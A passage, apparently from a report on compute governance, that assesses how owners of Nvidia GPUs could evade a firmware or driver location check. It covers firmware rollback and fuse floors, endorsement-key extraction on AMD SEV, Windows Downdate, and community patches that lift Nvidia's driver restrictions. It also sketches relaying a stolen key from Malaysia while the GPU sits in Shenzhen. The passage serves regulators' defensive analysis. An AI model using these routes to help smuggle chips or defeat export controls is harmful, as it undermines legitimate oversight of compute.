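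Someone also has to burn the fuse that raises the floor. Petrie suggests that the manufacturer do this in the factory for new chips, and that owners of existing chips do it when they first install the new firmware. The floor for a GPU already in a data centre therefore rises only if its owner cooperates.

### Six releases of one firmware

Suppose Nvidia publishes six releases of GSP-RM, with security versions 1 to 6. The governance check first appears in release 4. Release 5 has a flaw that lets the owner turn off the check, and release 6 fixes the flaw.

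| Floor f | Releases the owner can boot | How the owner can avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Boot 1, 2 or 3, which have no check, or exploit 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Boot 2 or 3, or exploit 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Boot 3, or exploit 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | Exploit 5 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | Exploit 5 |
| 6 | 6 | Find a new flaw |

Raising the floor from 1 to 3 uses two fuses but doesn't help the regulator, because release 3 still has no check. Only the steps to 4 and to 6 reduce what the owner can gain by rolling back.

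With the floor at 4, the owner of a GPU running release 4 can upgrade to release 5, the flawed one, and stay there without ever rolling back. Publishing release 6 doesn't stop him, because release 5 remains above his floor. Petrie points out that a single flawed release can stay exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners last updated before it came out. He recommends testing every release thoroughly before publication and, if a flaw gets through, telling owners to install the repair and raise the floor. Honest owners will probably follow that instruction, but it won't stop an owner who is using the flaw.

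Rollback protection only keeps a check on a chip that has already received it, so an owner who never updates can avoid the check even more easily. If his GPU left the factory with release 3, he can leave the firmware alone. The chip will keep running it, because it compares each release only with its own minimum version and can't detect that Nvidia has published a newer one. An H100 that reached Shenzhen before Nvidia added any check is in this position.

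Governance also requires raising the floor when a manufacturer normally would not. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines anti-rollback as preventing the installation of older software with exploitable vulnerabilities. Release 3 in the example predates the check but has no vulnerability, so a company following AMD's definition would have no reason to block it. A regulator would have to make Nvidia raise the floor to 4.

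### Revoking a signing key

A manufacturer can also block old firmware by revoking the key that signed it. If Nvidia had signed releases 1 to 5 with one key and release 6 with another, revoking the first key would block releases 1 to 5 and still allow release 6, just as raising f to 6 would.

Setting a minimum firmware version does not stop someone who has stolen a signing key. The thief can write firmware, label it version 200, which is above any minimum Nvidia has set, and sign it, so Nvidia has to revoke the key. For an ordinary flaw in release 5, revoking the key is worse than raising the minimum, because it also blocks any good firmware signed with the same key and uses up one of a small number of keys.

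### Nvidia's rollback protection

The H100 has some form of rollback protection. Petrie quotes the product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the chip. According to the brief, a component called the CEC implements "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". The CEC checks the GPU's firmware ROM before it lets the GPU start from it.

This CEC is evidently the external security chip that sits beside the GPU on some Hopper boards. Petrie reasons that rollback protection needs secure memory to store the lowest permitted firmware version, and concludes that the H100 has the main hardware features his licensing scheme requires. That is a fair inference about the board, but the secure memory could be in the CEC rather than the GPU. If the owner replaced the CEC, the FSP inside the GPU would need its own minimum permitted version to block an old release, and the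 passage from the brief mentions only the CEC's protection.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no floor or fuse inside the GPU, although their threat model covers software rollback.

The note in Nvidia's compatibility matrix about downgrading from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 doesn't settle whether a fuse blocks version 1.7.1, but it is possible to work out roughly which firmware the note covers. Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2* release notes, for its own H100 and H200 servers, label the package for the GPU tray (the part of the server that holds the GPUs) as 1.8.1. The package has the same file name in Nvidia's *Version 25.10.1* notes, which list the GPU tray's components:

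- the VBIOS;
- the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs to each other;
- the external root of trust;
- a management controller;
- a programmable logic chip;
- the switches and signal boosters on the link to the host.

GSP-RM, which comes with the driver, is not on the list, and neither the firmware ROM in the product brief nor the package in the compatibility note appears to include it. The best-documented rollback protection therefore covers the firmware stored on the board. GSP-RM is the most promising place for a location check on existing chips, but it has no publicly documented minimum version to prevent rollback.

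GSP-RM could still have a minimum version. The signed image could contain a version number that GSP-FMC compares with a fuse, and Nvidia might not have described this. But there is a commercial reason to doubt that Nvidia enforces a strict minimum. It maintains several driver series, and each needs its own matching GSP-RM. A minimum that blocked last year's GSP-RM could disable drivers that customers still use. A laboratory could settle the question by fully updating an H100 and testing whether it still works with a much older driver.

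An outside auditor would also want to read the floor, because they can't infer it from the running version. A GPU with a floor of 3 can run release 6 during an inspection and release 3 the next day. Petrie hopes Nvidia can add the floor to the GPU's signed attestation report if it isn't there already. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't mention such a field.

### Old firmware on AMD's first Epyc processors

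An experiment on AMD server processors shows how much damage an attacker can do when a processor doesn't enforce a minimum firmware version. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company cannot read it. Before sending any secrets, the customer asks for proof that a genuine AMD processor is providing this protection. The proof depends on the Chip Endorsement Key, a private key that each processor derives from a secret in its fuses.

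Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, examined Naples, the first generation of AMD's Epyc processors. AMD had already fixed a flaw in how the security processor's firmware verified signatures, but Naples had no rollback protection. The researchers could therefore put the vulnerable firmware back on a patched machine and use it to run their own code. They extracted the endorsement keys of three processors and proved it, without publishing the keys, by signing the title of their paper with them.

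An endorsement key taken from old firmware was still valid after the repaired firmware was reinstalled, because the key stayed the same for the life of the processor. A dishonest cloud company could use it to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

A key stolen from any SEV processor also put customers on other servers at risk, even if those servers had fully patched firmware. SEV lets a cloud company move a running virtual machine between servers, and the first server checks that the second is a genuine AMD system before sending the encrypted memory. An administrator with the stolen key could impersonate the second server and decrypt the memory.

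The same kind of failure would undermine location verification. If an owner could extract a GPU's identity key by running old firmware once, he could leave a small computer with the key in Malaysia and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. The computer would answer the landmark's messages on time, with valid signatures. A regulator should ask Nvidia which firmware the GPU runs now and whether firmware with a known flaw could ever have exposed the key.

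AMD had a partial remedy. It told the researchers that it could not update the permanent boot code in Naples, but that an update could burn fuses to change the key that authenticates the firmware. The processor would then have rejected all the vulnerable releases. Buhren and colleagues checked ten firmware files from five motherboard makers for signs of this change and found that the latest releases still used the old key. Other researchers had reported such flaws to AMD in 2018.

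Even revocation would not have been enough, because any endorsement key an attacker had already extracted would have remained valid, and customers could not have checked whether a particular processor had received the update. SEV let customers require a minimum version of its programming interface, but the firmware itself enforced that requirement, so altered firmware could report any version.

### Keys that change with the firmware version

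Buhren and colleagues proposed making the endorsement key depend on the firmware version. The permanent boot code would mix the chip's secret with the version number of the first replaceable program and pass that program only the result. That program would then mix in the version number of the next program. Old and new firmware would therefore produce different keys, and a customer could require the key that belongs to the repaired version.

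AMD introduced a design of this kind in 2021 with SEV-SNP, the successor to SEV, on its Milan processors. Shen and Qin describe its chain of hashes. The chip's secret seed corresponds to version 255. Hashing it once gives the seed for version 254, hashing that result gives the seed for 253, and so on down to 0. The boot code hashes the secret seed three times for firmware version 252 and five times for version 250, then passes the result to the firmware. The processor derives its signing key from that result.

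An attacker who takes over firmware version 250 can hash its seed to get the seed for 249. To get the seed for 251, he would have to run the hash backwards, which nobody knows how to do. AMD can therefore recover from a leaked key, which the original Naples design did not allow. It can publish a repaired release with a higher version, and customers can then refuse reports signed by lower versions.

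Newer firmware can also calculate the keys of older versions. AMD allows this on purpose, because some customers need time before they can accept reports from a new version. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, describes three version numbers that the processor tracks:

- the current version, which is the one running now;
- the committed version, which is the anti-rollback minimum;
- the reported version, which determines the signing key and may be lower than both.

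All three appear in the signed report. Powell calls the current version merely informational and suggests that customers ask whether the committed version fixes every vulnerability they care about. An auditor of AI chips would also want the committed version, because it indicates which firmware the machine may run later.

AMD's committed version may be weaker than a fuse. It evidently does not block every old release at startup, since Milan processors still run a vulnerable release that Shen and Qin exploited. AMD relies on the changing key to reveal the rollback to outsiders.

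Version-derived keys would also help a reporting design for GPUs, because a GPU running release 3 could not sign a report with the key for release 4. But the GPU would keep working, and a licensing design needs it to stop. A governance check would therefore benefit from combining these keys with a minimum firmware version set in fuses, which blocks the rollback.

The chain also depends on the original seed staying secret. Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan processors and could then forge reports for any firmware version.

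### Rollback through an update system

A manufacturer can also try to block old versions in the program that installs updates, but attackers can sometimes get around this. In August 2024, Alon Leviev, then a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, presented a tool called Windows Downdate at the Black Hat conference. According to SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks*, he took over the Windows Update process and used it to install older versions of critical parts of the operating system.

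This brought back flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, even on a fully patched computer. TechRadar's *This cyberattack downgrades your version of Windows to one unprotected against attacks* quotes Leviev's conclusion that the tool makes "the term 'fully patched' meaningless" on any Windows machine. Signature checks do little to stop this kind of attack because the old components are genuine Microsoft files. ReversingLabs describes later work in which Leviev found that a downgrade could let an attacker load unsigned kernel drivers on a patched system.

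Leviev had to defeat Microsoft's update process to achieve this. The owner of a GPU server is in a stronger position because he can edit the update program, as hobbyists did with nvflash in 2023. A determined owner can probably remove the barrier between HGX firmware 1.8.0 and 1.7.1 if it exists only in Nvidia's update program. Editing that program won't help him if the barrier is in the external root of trust or the GPU.

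### What a floor costs honest owners

Owners have good reasons to want older firmware. Nvidia's compatibility matrix advises some customers to use HGX Hopper firmware 1.7.0 because of a fault in 1.6.0. When eight GPUs served one protected virtual machine, the fault could make a GPU lose its connection to the server during startup. A customer who ran into it could presumably return to the previous version until the repair arrived. If 1.6.0 had raised the minimum version the hardware would accept, the customer would have been stuck with the fault until 1.7.0 came out.

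Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* and its guide for the Blackwell-based DGX B200 both have a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade". Downgrading is therefore a normal maintenance task for at least some components, although the chapters don't show that every component allows it. One-way updates also occur, even in products that nobody has proposed to use for governance. Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* warn that owners of that network card may be unable to return to versions before 40.45.1020.

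A floor can also cause trouble when parts of a cluster have different floors. Suppose a company has tested its software with release 5 and runs it on a thousand GPUs. One fails, and the replacement arrives from the factory with a floor of 6. The company can't install release 5 on it, so it has to run mixed versions or update the other 999. The update is quick (Nvidia gives about 12.5 minutes for the GPU tray of a DGX H100), but the company may have to test all its software again first.

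AMD's distinction between current and committed firmware reduces the risk. An operator can install a new release provisionally and roll back to the old one at any time before committing the new one. This is sensible for a company that wants the newest protection, but an owner who wants to keep the ability to roll back could leave the new release uncommitted forever. A regulator could allow a trial period of, say, 30 days and then require a signed report showing that the committed version has risen.

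Manufacturers may also hesitate to burn a fuse because the supply is limited and customers can't reinstall the old release if the new one turns out to be faulty. AMD apparently decided not to revoke the Naples key despite a public attack and a working revocation mechanism, which suggests that these concerns strongly influence manufacturers' decisions. A contract or regulation that relies on rollback protection should therefore specify which releases require a higher minimum firmware version and how soon the manufacturer must raise it.

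## Patched versions of Nvidia's own drivers

An owner doesn't need an old firmware release if the check is in host software, because he can edit that software. Owners of Nvidia's consumer cards have long done this. Nvidia sells similar chips at very different prices and has used software to withhold some features from the cheaper cards. Users got around at least four of these restrictions, three by modifying Nvidia's software and one by giving it false information.

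### The limit on video-encoding sessions

Nvidia's GPUs contain NVENC, a circuit that compresses video. Each conversion takes one encoding session, so a home media server converting several films at once needs several sessions. Nvidia used to limit consumer cards to three sessions at a time. Some Turing-based data-centre and workstation cards with the same encoding hardware could run up to 11 high-quality sessions, or 17 low-latency ones, according to Shilov's *Hack Boosts Video Encoding For Nvidia's Consumer GPUs*.

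The session limit was in the encoding library, a user-mode part of the driver stored on the server's disk. The patch altered this file to stop it from rejecting extra sessions. A later tool, *Future-proof NvENC & NvFBC patcher*, edits the same library but depends less on the exact driver version.

Users did not always know where the limit was. Mungai (2018), in *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC*, told other users of the video program FFmpeg that Nvidia had set the limit in firmware, but he recommended the driver patch in the same message. Editing a file on the host would not have helped if firmware inside the GPU had been counting the sessions, so the patch's success is good evidence that the limit was in the library.

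Ecosyste.ms' *nvidia-patch*, a catalogue entry for one copy of the project, gives July 2016 as its creation date, and a volunteer was still packaging the patch for new drivers in March 2025. Each driver update replaces the edited library, so users have to reapply the patch. Around January 2025, the project's issue list, Ecosyste.ms' *keylase/nvidia-patch issues and pull requests*, included an appeal for a new maintainer.

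Nvidia eventually raised the limit from three sessions to five on dozens of consumer products, from Maxwell to Ada, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs*. It did not change how many encoding circuits each card can use. The chip in the RTX 4090 has three, and all three work in the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, but only two work in the 4090. Published descriptions of the patch don't claim that it turns on the third.

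### Error code 43 in virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Many Linux users wanted to play Windows games in a virtual machine with direct access to their graphics card, an arrangement called passthrough. Nvidia supported this only on its professional cards. When a GeForce card was passed through, its Windows driver stopped with "code 43", a general error that means a device has reported a problem.

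The driver ran the test inside the virtual machine by looking for signs of a hypervisor. Users changed the virtual machine's settings to hide those signs, and the driver then worked normally. They didn't have to alter any of Nvidia's code, so a signature on the driver could not have stopped them.

Nvidia dropped the restriction with driver 465.89 at the end of March 2021. Kővágó (2021), in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, installed it the next day, removed the settings that had hidden his hypervisor and found that his GTX 980 still worked. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* points out that the chips had always been capable of passthrough. KitGuru's *Nvidia introduces GPU Passthrough beta support for Windows virtual machines* reports that official support covers desktop cards from the Kepler generation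 onwards and laptop cards from Maxwell onwards. It allows one virtual machine per card.

People still report code 43, but it can have causes other than the old restriction. In the forum thread *Windows 11 NVIDIA vGPU*, it appears on professional cards that Nvidia supports in virtual machines. One user reproduced it by turning on certain Windows features.

The same method could defeat a governance check in signed firmware that relies on the host for a fact, such as the date.

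### Sharing one card between several virtual machines

Nvidia's vGPU software divides one GPU among several virtual machines. Companies use it to give employees remote desktops. Nvidia supports it only on certain data-centre and professional cards, but in April 2021 Jonathan Johansson's tool vgpu_unlock made it work on many consumer cards. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* said this could save some users thousands of dollars.

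The tests ran in a background service and the kernel driver on the host, according to *NVIDIA研发：vGPU Unlock* (2022), a copy of the project's instructions. Both had to identify the card's model. The tool gave them the identity number of a supported model, according to Casas in *A Simple Mod Unlocks GPU Virtualization On NVIDIA GeForce Graphics Cards*. The identity stored in the GPU did not change, and Nvidia's host software had no independent way to check the number it received.

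The tool bypassed the restriction on hardware, but vGPU also requires a paid licence. Shah (2021), in *vGPU_Unlock Wiki*, still told users to get one from Nvidia, which offered a 90-day trial, and to run a licence server for their virtual machines.

Volunteers have kept the method working on older cards for years. Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock* notes that newer versions by other developers have overtaken the original. PolloLoco's widely copied guide, *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox*, supplies patches that each fit a single driver release. Its files were updated for driver 580.65.05 in September 2025. Nvidia stopped supporting Pascal and older cards from vGPU release 17.0 onwards, so those cards need extra patches to use the newer drivers.

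Nvidia has not relaxed this restriction. In the thread *vGPU for consumer hardware* on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked for unofficial access to vGPU. A reply signed "Simon" said that vGPU was a licensed product with development and support costs, and that he did not expect it ever to reach consumer cards. He did not say whether the hardware could support it.

### Direct transfers between GPUs

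When several GPUs run one AI model, they constantly exchange data. Peer-to-peer transfer (P2P) lets one GPU read or write another's memory directly, which is faster than passing the data through the server's main memory. Nvidia provides P2P on its professional cards but blocks it on recent high-end consumer cards, including the RTX 4090.

The block is in the kernel driver, whose source code Nvidia published in 2022. In 2024 the developers of tinygrad, an open-source AI framework, released a modified version that enabled P2P on the RTX 4090. Users build the modified driver and load it in place of Nvidia's. *Why bother with NCCL P2P?* (2025) describes a setup that also needed changes to some of the computer's firmware and boot settings.

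By February 2026 another developer's version covered the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090, according to *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026). The post's author thinks Nvidia blocks P2P purely to sell more professional cards, since in his experience the hardware supports it.

*Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a post on the forum of the AI software vLLM, describes a more detailed test. Nvidia's unmodified driver reported that P2P was unavailable between two RTX 5090s. With a patched kernel module, P2P became available, and the log showed that the cards were using it. Performance rose by only 2.7% on average in a single round of tests, which could easily be noise.

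Nvidia seems to have kept the restriction but made its drivers report it more clearly. In the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, users describe P2P tests failing on the RTX 4090. One later wrote that newer drivers correctly reported P2P as disabled, but by then he had switched to tinygrad's version.

### Which cards the workarounds cover

| Restriction | Where the test ran | Cards on which the workaround works | Driver versions | Latest evidence |
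|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding sessions | User-mode encoding library | Consumer cards whose drivers have the limit | At least 470.74 to 570.124.04, with a new patch for many releases | Packaged in March 2025 |
| Passthrough (code 43) | Windows driver in the virtual machine | GeForce cards, including a Maxwell GTX 980 | Before 465.89 | Unnecessary since March 2021 |
| vGPU | Host service and kernel driver | Most Maxwell, Pascal and Turing cards | From the 440 series to 580.65.05 | Patch files updated in September 2025 |
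| P2P | Kernel driver | RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 | Several, including 565.57.01 | Described in February 2026 |

The driver numbers for the encoding patch come from *Future-proof NvENC & NvFBC patcher* and a package by detian (2024), in *nvidia-patch*. The driver number for the P2P patch comes from *Enabling NCCL P2P Communication for NVIDIA RTX 4090 Workstations* (2025).

### Did moving the decision into the GPU stop the patches?

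The RTX 3090 is the most useful comparison because users have tried to remove two restrictions from it. The P2P patch works on it, but vgpu_unlock does not. Shah reports that a virtual machine could receive a share of an RTX 3090 but crashed as soon as its graphics driver started. In 2025, PolloLoco's guide still included a warning that RTX 30 (Ampere) and RTX 40 (Ada) cards would not work.

Demand for an unlock continued. Ecosyste.ms' *DualCoder/vgpu_unlock issues and pull requests*, which lists the original project's issues, includes requests for the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a data-centre card. No public report describes a working unlock for an unsupported card from Ampere or any later generation.

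Starting with the Ampere generation, Nvidia's vGPU software uses SR-IOV (single-root input/output virtualization), a hardware feature that makes one card appear to the server as several. NVIDIA's *Validated Platforms* lists SR-IOV as a feature of its Ampere GPUs, while Proxmox, which makes software for running virtual machines, says that earlier generations may not need it. The host software could divide up a Turing GPU once it accepted a false identity for the card, but an Ampere GPU has to present the extra devices itself, and the false identity does not make it do so.

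It is less clear what stops an RTX 3090 from presenting them. The RTX A6000, a professional card that supports vGPU, uses the same chip design, so the design can present them. Shah thinks Nvidia "most likely" disabled the feature in the VBIOS. A user in *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?* recalls instead that Nvidia had "physically fused off" the feature after the RTX 20 series. Neither gives evidence. The difference matters because different firmware might reverse a VBIOS setting but not a burnt fuse.

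In *Does mobile version of A5000 support vGPU?*, the owner of an Ampere laptop card tried to prepare it for vGPU with Nvidia's configuration tool. The tool warned that it would update the board's firmware, then refused because the card did not support the requested mode. This weakly suggests that board firmware helps determine whether a professional Ampere card can use vGPU. However, the tool runs on the owner's computer, so the refusal could have come from the tool itself, like the model check in nvflash that hobbyists overrode in 2023.

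Ampere is therefore weaker evidence for governance than it first appears. Nvidia rebuilt the feature around hardware that consumer cards either lack or cannot activate, rather than moving the old driver test into signed firmware. The failure of vgpu_unlock shows that a host patch is not enough when the GPU has to do something it is not set up to do. It shows much less about a location check in GSP-RM, which would have to stop a fully working GPU from doing its normal job.

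The P2P patch also shows that a newer chip does not protect a check that runs on the host. The RTX 5090 can't work without the GSP and its signed firmware, but Nvidia left the P2P block in the kernel driver, where users could remove it. A governance check in the kernel driver of a Blackwell data-centre GPU would be just as exposed.

A restriction moved into firmware may not last either, as the 48 GB versions of the RTX 4090 show. Casas also mentions that people had repeatedly cracked the RTX 3060's cryptocurrency-mining limiter.

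### Why driver signing did not stop the owners

Windows normally requires a valid signature on any driver that runs in its kernel. The computer's administrator can change the rules for this check, but not for the GPU's check on GSP-RM.

Windows has a test mode that lets developers load drivers without an official signature. Ecosyste.ms' *nvidia patcher* describes a project for modified Nvidia drivers that relies on this mode. It also mentions that companies' signing certificates sometimes leak, as Nvidia's did in 2022, but does not supply any, on the grounds that doing so would be illegal.

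Removing the limit on encoding sessions took even less effort, because the limit was in a user-mode library, which the kernel's signature rule does not cover. NVCleanstall, a program from TechPowerUp for customising Nvidia's drivers, offers the encoding patch as an option. It can also click through Windows' unsigned-driver warning automatically, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC*.

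Owners can also run a modified driver on Linux. Many versions load only signed kernel modules when the computer's own Secure Boot setting is on, but the owner can turn the setting off, or create a key, add it to the computer's list of trusted keys and sign the driver with it. The signed driver then loads with enforcement still on, because the computer accepts the owner's key just as it accepts the manufacturer's.

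Linux users need this option for ordinary maintenance. They often have to build Nvidia's kernel module on their own machines to match their version of Linux, and the setup in PolloLoco's guide rebuilds it automatically whenever the system installs a new kernel. Nvidia cannot sign a module before it is built, so the computer has to accept one signed with someone else's key.

Driver signing would restrict the administrator only if someone else controlled the list of trusted keys, as the manufacturer does on a games console. Data-centre operators would resist this because they run their own versions of Linux and need to repair them quickly. The alternative is to let operators run any driver and have a remote verifier identify it, if the evidence can be extended to cover the driver.

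### How far the comparison goes

Nvidia used these restrictions to protect its profit margins, and it did not try very hard to enforce them. It published the source code of the kernel driver that blocks P2P two years before tinygrad modified it. It also dropped the passthrough restriction and loosened the encoding limit, perhaps because neither was worth annoying customers. If the law required Nvidia to make a check hold up against tampering, it would probably put the check somewhere better protected than a library on the customer's disk.

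The attackers were also weaker than the ones a regulator would face. They were mostly volunteers who wanted to play games, convert films or run AI models at home. They published their work, so Nvidia could study every patch, and they updated their projects only when someone found the time. A company with thousands of smuggled GPUs could pay an engineer to develop patches privately. It could also stay on one patched driver for as long as its AI software supported that version. The lack of a public vGPU unlock for the RTX 3090 after five years is therefore only modest evidence that a well-funded team would fail.

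The owner of a data-centre GPU should also have fewer reliability problems than vgpu_unlock users did. Shah describes crashes and poor graphics performance with vgpu_unlock and tells readers never to use it in production, but those users were making a card do something Nvidia had never tested on it. An owner who removes a location check from an H100's driver leaves the card doing the work Nvidia designed and tested it to do, so the patched driver should be about as stable as the original.

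## Independent drivers and compilers

The hobbyists who patched Nvidia's drivers changed only a few lines. Other developers have replaced whole programs, including the kernel driver and the user-mode part of CUDA. Replacing a program removes any governance check it contains, so it matters how much of Nvidia's software an owner can do without.

### Nouveau and the missing fan control

Nouveau, the community Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, began in 2007. Its developers learned to control the GPUs by studying the hardware and Nvidia's own driver. Nouveau needs no firmware from Nvidia on the Kepler generation of 2012, according to Phoronix's *The NVIDIA vs. Open-Source Nouveau Linux Driver Benchmarks For Summer 2018* (2018).

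That independence ended in 2014 with the second version of the Maxwell generation, sold mainly as the GeForce GTX 900 series. Airlie's conference slides, *nouveau*, list it as the first generation with signed firmware. Ritger, who announced the change to nouveau's developers, suspected it would be unpopular. He also wanted Nvidia to publish the signed firmware separately from its own driver so that nouveau could use it.

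The first files did not arrive until February 2016, when Courbot (2016), in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, apologised for the wait and released firmware that let nouveau start the graphics engine on two Maxwell chips. Phoronix's *Nouveau's GTX 1000 Acceleration Support Queued In DRM-Next* reported that firmware for the GTX 1000 series, from the Pascal generation, followed in time for Linux 4.12. Neither release included firmware for the PMU (power management unit), the control processor that runs the fan.

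A GPU starts at low clock speeds, and the driver normally raises them when there is work to do. Nouveau's developers call this reclocking. Herbst (2016), one of those developers, wrote that fan control was missing on the newer Maxwell chips because it needed signed PMU firmware. In November 2017 he posted 32 patches that raised the clock speeds of GTX 900 cards. *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst* (Larabel, 2017) explained that the patches were meant only for laptops, cards without fans and cards with externally controlled fans. On an ordinary card, nouveau could not speed up the fan to cool the chip when higher clock speeds made it hotter.

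Most owners therefore stayed at the startup speeds, and the loss was severe. In January 2017 Larabel, in *Nouveau Git Maxwell vs. NVIDIA Linux Driver*, compared the two drivers on several cards. The GTX 980 belongs to the second version of Maxwell. The GTX 750 Ti is a cheaper card from the first version, which nouveau could reclock. The results are in frames per second:

| Game | GTX 750 Ti: nouveau | GTX 750 Ti: Nvidia's driver | GTX 980: nouveau | GTX 980: Nvidia's driver |
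|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | 25 | 74 | 9 | 129 |
| BioShock Infinite | 44 | 96 | 17 | 186 |
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 59 | 119 | 34 | 203 |
| Portal | 205 | 294 | 79 | 772 |
| Xonotic (ultra quality) | 188 | 230 | 86 | 285 |

In Dota 2, the GTX 980 ran only 7% as fast with nouveau as with Nvidia's driver. Across all nine tests, the GTX 980 was faster than the GTX 750 Ti when both used Nvidia's driver, but slower when both used nouveau. Low clock speeds don't explain the whole gap, because nouveau was also slower than Nvidia's driver on the GTX 750 Ti. Little had changed by the summer of 2018, when Phoronix found that reclocked Kepler cards ran several times faster under nouveau than the much newer GTX 980 Ti and GTX 1080 Ti.

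Nouveau's developers apparently never found a way to run their own code on the PMU, which is modest evidence that Nvidia's signature checks work. But they also needed firmware that they could legally give to every Linux user. Nvidia's proprietary driver already contained signed firmware for these GPUs, built directly into its binary according to threedots.ovh, and an owner who ignores Nvidia's licence can extract it. The impasse shows that outsiders struggled to replace Nvidia's firmware, but it reveals little about whether they could replace the driver.

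### GSP-RM and the generations left behind

On Turing and later GPUs, GSP-RM manages clock speeds and temperature, so a driver such as nouveau no longer has to program the PMU if it can communicate with GSP-RM. According to Collabora's *introducing nvk*, the GSP firmware contains everything needed to start the GPU and then loads the other firmware that parts of the GPU require.

Nouveau could now also use the same firmware as Nvidia's own driver. Nvidia had previously made special versions for nouveau. According to Airlie's slides, these had diverged from the firmware Nvidia itself used, and only Nvidia could really debug them.

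Nouveau gained GSP support with Linux 6.7 in January 2024. LWN reported that it initially used GSP-RM by default only on Ada, although users could turn it on for Turing and Ampere. Sensor monitoring did not work, and the driver could not yet handle faults. Nouveau has since added support for Hopper and Blackwell, again through the GSP, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*.

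The GTX 900 series, the GTX 1000 series and the Volta generation, which includes the V100 data-centre GPU, gained nothing from this because they have no GSP. Nvidia's 590 driver series also no longer supports Pascal (the GTX 1000 series) or anything older, according to Arch Linux's *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support*.

### Nova

Nova is a newer Linux driver written in the programming language Rust. It is independent of Nvidia's existing driver, but Nvidia's engineers develop it together with Red Hat's. Its developers eventually want it to replace both nouveau and Nvidia's open kernel modules, according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*.

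Nova supports only Turing and later generations because it relies on GSP-RM. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, one part of the driver, nova-core, starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and the other, nova-drm, will accept requests from programs. The first code, submitted for Linux 6.15, was only a skeleton, which Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* (2025) puts at 387 lines, including comments and blank lines. By December 2025 the code had grown to 10,127 lines and could start the GSP on Ampere and Ada.

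Support for the chips that matter most to export control came later:

- In December 2025 Hubbard (2025), in *[PATCH 00/31] gpu*, posted code that started GSP-RM on Hopper and Blackwell and asked it for the GPU's name. He had tested it on a single Blackwell chip, and not on Hopper.
- In early 2026 he wrote, in a message that LWN published, that Hopper "might work but is not yet tested". He had not yet considered Blackwell data-centre GPUs.
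- In June the code submitted for Linux 7.2 covered the chips in the A100 and H100 and a data-centre Blackwell chip, as Larabel (2026), in *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*, reported.
- In October, Hubbard and Danilo Krummrich of Red Hat told a conference in Prague that Nova could start the GSP on generations from Turing to Blackwell, according to IlSoftware.it.

A driver must do much more than start the GSP before anyone can train a model with it. A patch series from June, Courbot (2026), in *[PATCH v5 0/5] gpu*, was still adding a way for nova-drm to call nova-core. No program can use the GPU through Nova without that connection. The October talk still listed CUDA and general computing through Vulkan (an open programming interface for graphics and computing) as future work. Nova's interface also differs from that of Nvidia's kernel driver, so somebody will have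 to adapt the user-mode software to run on Nova.

Nova replaces none of the signed firmware. It follows the startup sequences described earlier, which end with GSP-RM on every generation it supports.

### Doing without Nvidia's user-mode software

NVK is an open-source Vulkan driver that replaces Nvidia's user-mode graphics driver and can run on top of nouveau or, eventually, Nova. The kernel driver underneath loads the signed firmware, not NVK. Nvidia has given NVK's developers some help. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Has Been Supplying NDA'ed Docs To Red Hat*, Airlie said that Nvidia had given Red Hat information under a confidentiality agreement and that he had used it to add Blackwell support.

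NVK can run AI software that has a Vulkan version, but most AI software uses CUDA. Tinygrad, a framework whose developers also released the modified driver for P2P transfers, can use an Nvidia GPU in two ways. According to Adventures with TinyGrad's *Misc 2*, one calls Nvidia's CUDA library, as ordinary programs do, while the other skips the library and sends requests straight to the driver.

*LibreCUDA* does something similar for programs already compiled for CUDA. It uses Nvidia's open kernel modules to set up the GPU, copies the compiled program onto it and starts the program through the GPU's command queue.

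Either project would bypass a governance check in Nvidia's CUDA library, even though the library is closed-source. The owner would not have to find or understand the check, because their programs would never call the library. However, both projects still use Nvidia's kernel driver, which loads GSP-RM on recent GPUs.

An owner can also run an Nvidia GPU on a computer for which Nvidia makes no current driver. PC Gamer's *Apple rubberstamps an open source driver to allow Nvidia GPUs to run* describes a Mac mini using an open-source driver to run an RTX 50-series card in an external USB4 dock. The card is a Blackwell GPU, so this driver presumably also has to load GSP-RM.

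### A replacement kernel driver that runs CUDA

The most ambitious project, Nvdriver, by the AI developer Eric Hartford, appeared at the end of 2026. It replaces Nvidia's kernel driver but keeps the interface that CUDA expects. Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks* quotes the project's claim that it works with unmodified CUDA, PyTorch (a widely used AI framework) and NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. Hartford tested it on a server with eight V100s and says it passed his CUDA tests and ran multi-GPU PyTorch jobs.

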